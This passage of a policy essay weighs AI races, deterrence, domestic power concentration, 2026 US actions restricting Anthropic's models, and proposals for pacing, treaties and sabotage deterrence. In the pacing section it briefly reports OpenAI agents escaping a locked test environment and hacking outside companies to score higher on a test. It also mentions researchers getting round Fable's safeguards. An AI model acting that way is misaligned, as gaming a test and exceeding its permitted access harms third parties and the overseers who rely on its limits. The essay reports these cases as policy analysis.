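Aschenbrenner complains about "unreasonable regulation and delay", but he wants the United States to build a lead partly so that it has time to be careful. He thinks a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety, while a two-year lead would let the country pause for six months at a critical moment, or move a large share of its compute from making models stronger to making them safe.

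On this view, a lead is there to be used. A rule that slows the country down by six months would be disastrous with a two-month lead but might be an excellent use of a two-year one. So the claim that any rule that shortens the lead defeats its own purpose is false as stated, by Aschenbrenner's own account. He can consistently oppose only rules that use up more of the lead than the country can spare, or that achieve too little in return. The argument doesn't apply to rules that don't shorten the lead at all, such as a ban on using autonomous weapons against Americans.

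Amodei goes further and wants binding rules now, including a testing law modelled on how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that provoked Trump and Sacks, he argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Bauschard quotes him as agreeing with Bessent that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Amodei would still let regulation slow development by up to the size of the lead, while the administration would rather keep the whole lead.

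### A coalition of democracies

Amodei's way to make the lead larger, and so leave more room for rules, is an alliance. Its members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with each other and together deny them to adversaries. He regards two bills before Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a good first step towards this. The members would also:

- test models for dangerous abilities to compatible standards, so that a company wouldn't face a different regime in each country;
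- build cyberdefences and drones together, and share intelligence;
- spread the economic benefits, for example by approving new drugs jointly;
- reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like the ones Amodei proposes for the United States.

The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and admit others that met its standards. Amodei wants membership to be so valuable, and exclusion so harmful, that ideally the whole world would eventually join. If some regimes stayed out, he thinks democracies would still be in the best position to contain them.

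This is probably the most serious attempt to reconcile the two explanations of power concentration. Access to chips would depend on accepting civil-liberties rules, so a government would gain by accepting them. With common testing standards, an American company would also lose less ground to competitors in allied countries, though the standards would not help it against competitors in China.

The coalition's weak point is enforcement against its largest member. Amodei wants each state to keep full authority over its own affairs. If the United States began using AI to repress its own citizens, the other members could protest or expel it, but it has most of the world's AI compute, and they would be expelling the country they most depend on. The coalition might well restrain a small member sliding into autocracy, but it would be much less useful against the United States, the government that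 law-first advocates worry about most.

### The realist theory behind the argument

Scholars of international relations would recognise most of this as realism. Realists start from anarchy, by which they mean only that no authority stands above states. A citizen who fears a neighbour can call the police, but a state has to provide for its own security. It can't be sure what its rivals intend, and a friendly government may give way to a hostile one, so it looks mainly at what they could do. This is also why the security dilemma arises even between states that only want to be left alone.

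Realists disagree about how much power is enough. Kenneth Waltz thought that states mainly want to be secure, and that a state that seeks too much power usually provokes others to unite against it. John Mearsheimer thinks that great powers try to get as much power as they can, because only the strongest is really safe. The race-first argument is closer to Mearsheimer's view. No state has been able to dominate the whole world, but superintelligence might make that possible. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that a state with a decisive advantage could take international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy". One state would then have authority over the others, and every state would want to be that state, or at least to stop a rival from becoming it. Rendall and colleagues think that racing for this position is a mistake,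 partly because the United States is not guaranteed to win.

Realism explains why the United States would fear a Chinese lead, but it doesn't show that a Chinese lead would be worse for the world than an American one, because it mostly ignores how states are governed. A realist in Beijing would advise Xi to reach superintelligence before the Americans, for the same reasons that a realist in Washington would give the president. The argument that a Chinese lead would be worse because China is an autocracy depends instead on beliefs, which may be right, about how the two systems treat the people in their power.

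Realists also typically hold that a weaker state can protect itself by getting nuclear weapons. If those weapons still deter attacks in a world with superintelligence, a state could survive coming second in the AI race, though it would be unpleasant.

### Whether AI could cancel a nuclear deterrent

The political scientist James Fearon thinks nuclear deterrents will still work. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he points out that an attacker can escape nuclear retaliation only by destroying practically all of the enemy's weapons before they can be used, or by stopping practically all of them on the way.

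To destroy a rival's nuclear forces, a state would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at almost the same moment. That takes thousands of steps, each of which might fail, and nobody can rehearse the attack under real conditions. So even a superintelligent adviser couldn't give the state's leader a reliable estimate of the chance of success. The defender can also make the attack harder quite cheaply. It can deploy decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks, and choose where to move its forces by tossing a coin in a private room, which no AI could predict. If new sensors made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States could put missile submarines in Lake Superior and Russia could use Lake Baikal.

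Perfect missile defence wouldn't be enough either, because a warhead doesn't have to arrive by missile. Smugglers get huge volumes of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and Fearon sees no reason why a desperate state couldn't sneak small nuclear devices into an enemy's territory the same way and hide them there. Russia is already developing a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences.

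Fearon uses North Korea to show how much a nuclear deterrent can protect a weak state. It has 7% of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and the United States, despite its far larger arsenal, hasn't persuaded it to give them up. Before nuclear weapons, Fearon writes, wars between great powers were like wrestling matches, which the stronger side tended to win. Now they are more like auctions, in which states bid by running the risk of nuclear war and the side that cares more can outbid the stronger one. A lead in AI would make a state stronger, but a weaker nuclear state that cared more could still prevail.

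Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani made a similar case in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours. They argued that even a first strike that destroyed 95% of an arsenal would change little. If the arsenal held 600 warheads, 30 would survive, and few leaders would accept losing 30 cities for any gain.

The best replies concern the speed of AI progress. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* observes that military technology has always advanced slowly enough for a rival to protect its deterrent in time. If self-improving AI took over weapons research, the leader might jump years or decades ahead before the other side could react. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* estimates that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten, and that states with weaker AI would struggle to build countermeasures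 quickly enough. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast progress could open dangerous windows of vulnerability.

These replies seem stronger against some of Fearon's countermeasures than others. A state that needs a new fleet of submarines may well not build it in time. But decoys, isolated networks and codebooks are old technology, and China can have them ready before anyone builds superintelligence. The leading state also has to manufacture its own weapons, and AI will probably speed up manufacturing less than design. So a lead of a few months seems unlikely to produce a disarming strike that a sane government would risk. That conclusion is much less certain if the lead is several years and robots are building the factories.

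Fearon concedes more about conventional war. A state that used AI first might seize disputed territory, and China might disable American forces in the Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He agrees that the defender's delay in adapting could matter in such cases. These losses would be serious for the United States and worse for Taiwan, but they fall well short of the world domination that the race-first argument depends on.

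Leaders may believe in a decisive advantage that doesn't exist. In another chapter of the same volume, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers expect, and a government that wrongly feared that its deterrent was at risk might still attack.

### Whether the race has a finish

The economist Jason Furman doubts that anyone can win the AI race. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Who'll Win AI Race?*, he says that it has no finish line and that fewer and fewer users will need the very best model. He compares frontier AI to a car whose top speed keeps rising from 300 to 400 to 500 miles an hour, which matters to racing drivers when most people are fine with 100. He makes exceptions for cybersecurity and some cutting-edge research. Those are two of the fields that matter most to people who fear a decisive military advantage, so his argument applies better to the economy than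 to war.

A related objection draws on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that national power depends more on how well a technology spreads through the economy than on who invents it. Segal reports that the European Union, India, Japan and other middle powers are hoping that something like this is true. If Ding is right, the United States could have the best model and still lose ground to a country that put good enough models into more of its factories. Bauschard asks what a country is supposed to lead in. Besides software, AI-driven drones need minerals, components, energy and trained units, which a high benchmark score doesn't provide. He would count a lead as strategic only if it changed what one side could do to the other, worked at scale, and lasted beyond the next model release.

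Recursive self-improvement is the usual answer to Furman and Ding as well. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes how it could quickly turn a small lead into a large one. The leader could then interfere with its rivals' AI projects while building up its own economy, industry and armed forces. Hardly anyone would need the best model for daily work, but AI research would, and that might be enough to make the lead matter. Segal accepts that the middle powers would never catch up in that case.

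Even so, someone has to manufacture what the research makes possible. Fearon suspects that the biggest military gains will go to the state that best uses AI to make its defence industry more efficient, which he thinks will depend more on government and society than on AI itself. This is close to the diffusion argument, and it means the state with the better model may not win. Aschenbrenner expects robots to remove this manufacturing bottleneck, and if they do it quickly, a short lead could become very large.

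But the larger the advantage, the harder it is to trust anyone with it. Fearon remarks that if AI could do anything the laws of physics allow, there would be little point in racing to get it first, because no accountability mechanism would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with it. Bauschard asks why anyone assumes the United States would still control such a system. The country can give up some of a modest lead to regulate AI at home, but a decisive lead would give whoever commands the AI in Washington the same power over Americans that Aschenbrenner fears Beijing would have over the world.

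## The case that rivalry itself concentrates power at home

Competition between states may be one cause of concentrated power inside them, so it may be a mistake to choose between regulation and rivalry as explanations. A government that fears a rival has reasons to gather money, technology and secrets into fewer hands, and frightened citizens are more likely to let it. On this view, the United States could beat China to superintelligence and lose its own democracy in the process. The general argument is much older than AI, and the Cold War was a serious test of it.

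### The garrison state

The best-known name for this fear comes from the American political scientist Harold Lasswell. In *The Garrison State* (1941), he considered a world in which "specialists on violence" had displaced businessmen as the most powerful group in society. He reasoned that once bombers could kill people at home as easily as soldiers at the front, everyone would share the danger, and whoever directed the fighting would have to manage the entire country as one enterprise. Officers would learn to run factories and public relations, and would judge every social change by its effect on fighting power. Legislatures would disappear, or meet briefly each year to ratify what the leadership had already decided. Plebiscites would replace elections, and the rulers would still speak in the name of the people.

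Lasswell called this "no dogmatic forecast". He thought it probable enough that scholars should plan their work around it.

The rulers he described still needed other people, though. Workers could easily sabotage an assembly line, so he expected the rulers to keep up morale by evening out incomes and giving everybody work. But he expected the state to treat unskilled labourers with less consideration, and to send many of them to compulsory labour, because their value was falling in both industry and war. AI that could do most jobs might put nearly everyone in that position, and a garrison state run by machines would have much less reason to share anything.

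The sociologist Charles Tilly (1985) argued in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* that European kings who fought their neighbours needed men, food and money, and that collecting these required tax offices, police and courts. It also required disarming the local lords who might resist. Nobody planned the modern state, but war kept enlarging it, and it seldom shrank back afterwards. British taxes rose from 15% to 24% of national income during the Napoleonic Wars, and in general a wartime peak set a new minimum for peacetime.

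Tilly compared governments to protection rackets, which create a danger and then charge people for protection from it. The comparison fits a security dilemma well, because a government whose AI programme alarms a rival can cite the rival's response, perhaps sincerely, as a reason for more power at home.

But in Tilly's account war also helped to create limits on rulers. When people resisted taxes and conscription vigorously enough, kings conceded rights, assemblies and courts of appeal. He contrasted this with twentieth-century states whose armies got their weapons and training from abroad. Those armies had never needed to bargain with their own populations, and they overshadowed every other organisation in the country. (Tilly admitted that the essay contained "no evidence worthy of the name"; it was a theoretical argument drawn from his historical work.)

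A state that got its soldiers and much of its revenue from a few AI companies would look more like those client states than like early modern England. It would still have the usual reasons to centralise in a conflict, but most citizens would have nothing they could withhold to win rights.

### Why the Cold War did not produce one

The United States faced a nuclear-armed rival for more than four decades and remained a democracy. Friedberg's *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000) tries to explain why. Between 1945 and about 1961 the American government built five sets of institutions for creating military power. Two raised money and manpower, and the others directed resources into weapons production, military research and supporting industries. Friedberg finds that each was chosen over a serious alternative that would have demanded more from society and given Washington more control.

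He gives much of the credit to the separation of powers, which obstructed anyone who wanted to centralise. He also credits a widespread distrust of strong government, which some of the highest officials shared. He thinks this restraint helped the United States win, because it protected the economy and kept the public willing to continue the contest.

Another explanation is that nuclear weapons made a huge army unnecessary, so Washington never needed a stronger state. Friedberg replies that nuclear weapons allowed more than one response, and that domestic politics determined which one the United States chose. The Soviet Union had nuclear weapons too and responded to them very differently, and some influential Americans proposed ways of preparing for nuclear war that would have required a far more powerful government.

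Many historians see more of a garrison state than Friedberg does. The Claremont Review of Books contrasts his book with Michael Hogan's *A Cross of Iron*, although Hogan too accepts that the outcome could have been much worse. The disagreement is partly about what the state's growth should be measured against. Friedberg thinks the American state grew, but far less than one would expect given the outside pressure.

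His argument is good evidence that a democracy can compete for decades without becoming like its opponent, but it is less reassuring about AI. Many of the obstacles he describes constrained the government when it had to ask for something, such as taxes from Congress or young men for the draft. Private companies pay for frontier AI, and it needs no conscripts, so a president who wants control over it may not need Congress to vote for anything.

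### Power over rivals and power over citizens

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) applies the argument to AI. It starts from what advocates of a race believe, which is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman conclude that, on these assumptions, a race would be extremely dangerous even for the winner. It might provoke a war before anyone finished, or end with a system that nobody controls. Even if the United States avoided both, it would have built something that could end its own democracy.

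An AI system strong enough to overwhelm a great power's armed forces could also overwhelm anyone at home. A handful of people would control it, perhaps in one company or one part of the national security establishment. They would have the same decisive advantage over other Americans that the United States had over its rivals. A coup would be much more likely to succeed, and democracy would depend on the goodwill and competence of those few people.

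Overwhelming force can't be the whole explanation. The American military could already defeat any domestic opponent, but no president has used it to seize power. Nuclear weapons are more destructive, but they can't be used to arrest a senator. The military differs from an AI system because soldiers can refuse orders. Katzke and Futerman recognise this, and want any such system to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, for the same reason that people want soldiers to refuse illegal orders.

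Working out how to do that would take time, and would need political philosophers as well as engineers. A race leaves less time for this work. It also encourages secrecy, because a project has to keep out spies to keep its lead. Katzke and Futerman mention computers cut off from outside networks, intense surveillance and extreme centralisation. Much of this would also keep out journalists and independent auditors.

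The claim that development in a race would "necessarily" happen without public input is probably too strong. Congress already has committees that supervise secret programmes, and their members could inspect an AI project without revealing it to Beijing. But these committees depend heavily on what the agencies show them, and they would have to understand a system that might be changing every week.

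Katzke and Futerman also suggest that superintelligence may be incompatible with democracy no matter how it is built, because no institution could effectively limit so much power. If that is right, rivalry is a much less important cause, since a single country developing superintelligence slowly and openly, with no competitor, would have the same problem. Their milder claim, that racing makes a bad outcome more likely by removing time and scrutiny, doesn't depend on this incompatibility.

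Their argument answers people who believe AI could give a state a decisive military advantage, but it could still hold if James Fearon is right that nuclear deterrents will survive. Those deterrents don't protect American citizens from their own government. AI that could never disarm China might still be good enough to watch every official in Washington and replace the soldiers who would refuse to take part in a coup. So the domestic danger could arrive well before the military advantage that was supposed to justify the risk, or without that advantage ever arriving.

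Katzke and Futerman distinguish racing to superintelligence from trying to keep a broad technological advantage, and they don't want the United States to stop competing in technology generally. They think states would prefer mutual restraint on superintelligence if each could trust the other to hold back.

### One Western project or several

Rivalry would affect American institutions most directly if the government merged the leading AI companies' work to beat China. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note, examines whether that would be wise. AGI is artificial general intelligence, which was also the goal of the Manhattan Project-style program that the congressional China commission proposed.

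Merging AI companies' efforts into a single project would concentrate power partly by removing competitors that have a commercial motive to expose one another's misconduct. Competition also pushes companies to sell their best models before someone else does. A single project could keep its strongest systems to itself, leaving the rest of the world further behind.

A single project would also be closer to the government. There is only one president, as Forethought points out, and officials have limited attention, so they can involve themselves more deeply in one project than in several. The government and the developer would become less independent of each other, leaving fewer positions from which anyone could resist a concentration of power.

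The strongest reasons for merging are speed and security. Pooled chips might give the United States a longer lead, which would let it pause at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal the American models, or even blockading Taiwan. A large government project would probably be more bureaucratic, and leaders who had justified it as the way to beat China would find it politically difficult to pause, however far ahead they were.

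Security is similarly uncertain. One project would have fewer systems to defend and could draw on the government's best protection, but it would attract more serious attacks, probably earlier. Several projects may be only as safe as the worst-protected one. The government could reduce that difference by requiring high standards from all of them or by supplying the protection itself.

Forethought concludes that nobody should be very confident either way, but its best guess is that merging would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. The government could limit that power by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, and by forbidding the project to lobby or invest in the media. But officials could reverse these policies, whereas companies with competitors have to keep selling to survive. Forethought has seen no plan that would reliably stop such a project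 from ignoring its limits once it was powerful enough.

This conclusion depends on Forethought's judgment that merging wouldn't greatly reduce the risk of losing control of AI. Someone who thought a single project would be much more careful might accept the political danger. A middle course between one project and several independent ones is to keep the companies separate but require them all to get approval from the same officials. The United States moved some way towards that in 2026.

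### What the American government did in 2026

The year's first confrontation was the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, which led the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) dates this to February, while the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* puts it in March and notes that the label usually applies to foreign adversaries. When Yascha Mounk asked why domestic surveillance was such a sticking point, the policy analyst Dean Ball cited the data agencies can acquire without a warrant. Congress hadn't closed that gap, so a supplier's contract was setting some of the limits that a statute could have set. The blacklisting remained in force after the appeals court's ruling in September.

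The White House was meanwhile deciding how to supervise AI models that had become very good at hacking. Trump planned to sign an executive order on 21 May but withdrew it, worried that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). On 2 June he signed a similar order, published in the Federal Register as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

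Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Trump gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A participating company could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the company and officials would choose together. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

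Ten days later, on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, imposing what looked very much like licensing on its two most advanced models. Fable 5 was on public sale. Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer safeguards, and only selected organisations could use it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't separate users by nationality at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody.

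Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around Fable's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the method found a few minor flaws that were already known, and it said other public models could find them too. The government had also helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. According to the Atlantic Council, an unnamed White House official gave Politico a different account, describing the controls as a last resort after officials had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate.

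Lutnick relied on two legal provisions:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

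Mayer Brown considers this use of both provisions unprecedented. The department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology. It also treated use of a model over the internet as an export, although its published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 took the opposite view of remote access to software. A bill to give it power over remote access was still before Congress, which suggests at least some legislators thought it lacked that power. Lutnick also used a provision about particular countries to cover every foreigner. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive struck down.

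On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos again. The same day OpenAI said it would release its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group at first, at the government's request. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company did not think this "should become the long-term default". On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on Anthropic, and Fable returned the next day. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos would remain available only to approved American organisations.

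### Oversight or unchecked power

One can read all this as the government doing work that Congress had neglected. Models that find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them are dangerous in the wrong hands, and no statute governed their release. Anthropic itself believes the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* describes the order's classified tests as a basis for a workable mandatory system, because a regulator first needs a way to measure when a model has become dangerous. Giving Mythos to the defenders of critical infrastructure first also resembles what Forethought recommends for hacking ability.

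Critics reply that the executive acquired a licensing power without any law to define it. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) calls the result a "licensing system in disguise". The progressive Center for American Progress, which rarely agrees with Cato about regulation, calls the framework voluntary "in name only" in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) recalls its author's prediction, made when Trump signed the order, of an involuntary preapproval regime. Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) takes the restrictions on GPT-5.6 as evidence that the policy extended beyond Anthropic.

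The critics' strongest evidence is how little anyone outside the executive could check. An article in Just Security points out that the administration could lawfully create a mandatory permit system only by invoking an existing statute or getting Congress to pass a new one. In practice, the administration used a private letter to one company and a request to another. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the Anthropic controls had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one, according to S&P Global (2026). Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August. They still hadn't published it in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

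Both readings can be true, because a government can respond to a real danger and expand its own power at the same time. But the need for oversight is the only point in the administration's favour, and it doesn't explain the secrecy. Officials could have published the standard a model has to meet and given companies a way to appeal, while keeping the details of a hacking method classified. Without a published standard, the safest thing a company can do is guess what officials want and do it.

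A government's power to switch off an AI company's best model in an evening might reassure people who mainly fear the company's chief executive, but it alarms those who mainly fear a president. It also weakens one of Forethought's reasons for preferring several projects, because companies that all need permission from the same officials are less independent than they look. Officials who help choose the "trusted partners" also influence who gets the strongest capabilities first, and exclusive access is one route to an AI-enabled coup. There is no public evidence that anyone used the June arrangements for that purpose.

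### How much of this was due to rivalry

Lutnick's stated reason was about foreign rivals. Reuters, which saw the letter, reported that officials feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use Anthropic's models (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). The administration also relied heavily on legal tools meant for foreign threats. It applied a label usually reserved for adversaries to an American supplier, and its use of export law took a product away from Americans, if only as a side effect. Without these powers, it would have had to persuade the companies or go to Congress.

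But rivalry doesn't fully explain the ban. Criminals can exploit software flaws too, so a government with no foreign rival would still have worried about Fable. The ban also covered Canadians and Anthropic's own engineers, which seems broader than necessary if the aim was to keep the model from Chinese spies.

Fear of China sometimes protected the companies, too. It was apparently why Trump withdrew his first order in May. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he presented the review with Anthropic as support for American leadership in AI, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. RANE thought the restrictions might slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. A president who wants to beat China in AI has some reason to leave the leading American companies alone, at least until their models start to look dangerous.

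The events of 2026 support a narrower claim than Lasswell's. Rivalry gave the executive legal powers and a justification for secrecy, but it pushed policy in both directions. The order's disclaimer about licensing shows that the distrust of government Friedberg credits with limiting the Cold War state was still present. But this time it helped prevent formal rules, while officials kept intervening one company at a time. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes this as an ad hoc system.

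Congress could weaken this connection between rivalry and executive power without China's cooperation. The Atlantic Council wants a law that would bind both this administration and future ones, and such a law could set public criteria for restricting a model. The law would address much of what went wrong in June. It would do less about the danger that Katzke and Futerman describe, because a group that already controlled a decisive superintelligence could ignore it.

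## The case for agreed restraint between rivals

If rivalry gives governments a reason and an excuse to concentrate power, the rivals could agree to compete less. Supporters of this approach accept that no country can safely hold back alone, and conclude that the United States should negotiate. An agreement would also make domestic laws easier to pass, since opponents could no longer object that such laws hand the lead to China. Proposals range from a short delay between one AI model and the next to a ban on superintelligence that might last decades.

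| Proposal | What it would limit | Who would have to agree | What would follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing | How fast companies use new models to build better ones | Congress or the companies first, other governments later | Under a domestic law, regulators could block training, use or release |
| Treaty against superintelligence | The size of training runs, and some AI research | The United States and China, then nearly everyone else | Sanctions, then action to disrupt the project |
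| Joint international project | Who may develop the most advanced AI | The states that would otherwise build it alone | Depends on the design |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Any state's attempt to get superintelligence first | Nobody, though some understandings would help | Rivals would sabotage the project |

### Pacing

Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world had no tools for slowing everyone down together. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop such tools. On the first evening the signers made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's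 AI staff. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reported 1,224 signers the next day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed, and their companies endorsed the statement.

The signers asked only for the means to slow down if that ever became necessary, so people could sign without thinking the time had come (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). But a week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the incident had forced the company to pause its own training (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). By September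 Pachocki was going further than the statement, hoping that voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace" until the companies had shared safety standards (Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) turned the idea into a plan with three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company admits outside evaluators, with access like an employee's, who check that it keeps its safety commitments.
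2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult for competitors to do, so they would need governments' help.
3. Democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He now believes that an extra year or two spent on making AI do what its developers intend could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would start the third step with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons. A mutual "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement might come later.

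On 30 November he published a second essay with five principles for legislation, which would apply to companies at or near the frontier. The Japanese outlet Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes them in detail:

- Companies would have to assess a new model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally and when they release it. They would also disclose serious incidents.
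- The government, or a body it approves, would test and audit the models, and could block their training, internal use or release if the risk to society was unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators would get access close to an employee's.
- After a large jump in capability, a company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next generation. The regulator could extend the wait.
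- Models above a given level of capability would have to meet matching safety and security standards, and the authorities could stop their training or deployment if they fell short.

Anthropic is testing a 14-day version of the wait, during which it may use a new model for safety and security research but not to build a stronger one. It has also put off the main training of its next model from November to January.

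The wait would help with concentration of power as well as safety, because it would give outsiders time to learn what a company has before it gets further ahead. But it would limit only how often a company can release a new generation, not how large an advance each one is. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow at most four generations a year and a 60-day wait at most six, but those could still add up to a great deal of progress. The effect of the wait therefore depends heavily on whether regulators use their power to extend it.

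The principles also need people willing to enforce them. Mowshowitz supports risk assessments but thinks a company could game them if it wanted to. He also finds that evaluators haven't received the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

### A treaty against superintelligence

Two draft treaties would halt dangerous AI development rather than slow it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) sets out a worldwide moratorium, using principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. A more detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that thinks AI developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe before they build it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher,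 Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The limit is below what companies have already used, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could still use existing models.

To enforce the caps, the parties would ban anyone from keeping the equivalent of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about two years at full speed to perform 10²⁴ operations.

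A cap on compute would not stay effective for long by itself, because better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given capability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run of 10²² operations, which would need no approval, would achieve what now takes 10²⁴. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but see no other way to keep the cap effective.

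Under the proposed treaty, the United States and China would form an Executive Council that acts only when both agree, and each could veto decisions by the treaty's technical staff. Other states would have to follow. MIRI estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause, and that if only the two powers made a pact, someone else might catch up in a couple of years.

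A party suspected of cheating would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only after the Council had approved the inspection by consensus, so it seems either power could block an inspection of itself. Each power would also rely on its own intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers, whom the parties would offer asylum. A state that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If those failed, the other parties could disrupt its project by whatever means they had.

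The halt might last decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once researchers have a several-year record of solving AI safety problems, and perhaps once governments have dealt with unemployment and concentrated power. They concede that the treaty would mean giving up some of AI's benefits and the American lead, and that no government is yet willing to sign it. They would begin with transparency and confidence-building, then add stricter limits in stages.

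### A joint international project

States could also allow only one international project to build superintelligence. The precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected. Some people call the modern version a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. If China and the United States built superintelligence together, neither would have to fear the other getting it first.

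Rendall and colleagues expect such a project to meet some of the obstacles that defeated control of atomic energy. It would also leave no competitor outside, which is the problem Forethought found with merging the Western projects, but on a world scale. Members that distrust each other might watch the project more closely than one government would, but someone would still have to decide what the finished system does and for whom.

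Rendall and colleagues are more hopeful about joint research on safety, which might succeed even if every larger scheme failed. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No state gains if its rival loses control of an AI system, so each has reason to share what it learns, even without a treaty. Sharing safety research would reduce the danger of an accident but do little about concentrated power, because a method that makes AI reliably obey its operator would work equally well for a dictator.

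### Deterrence by sabotage

A state could instead restrain a rival by threatening to wreck its AI project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that a voluntary moratorium would work, because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They expect fear to be more effective, because if one state is close to superintelligence, its rivals are in danger whether it keeps or loses control of the system, and so have strong reasons to stop the project before it finishes. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

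Rivals could go up a ladder of responses:

1. Spies find out what the project is doing.
2. Hackers or bribed insiders secretly damage the training, so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Open cyberattacks hit data centres or the power stations that supply them.
4. Missiles hit the data centres.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

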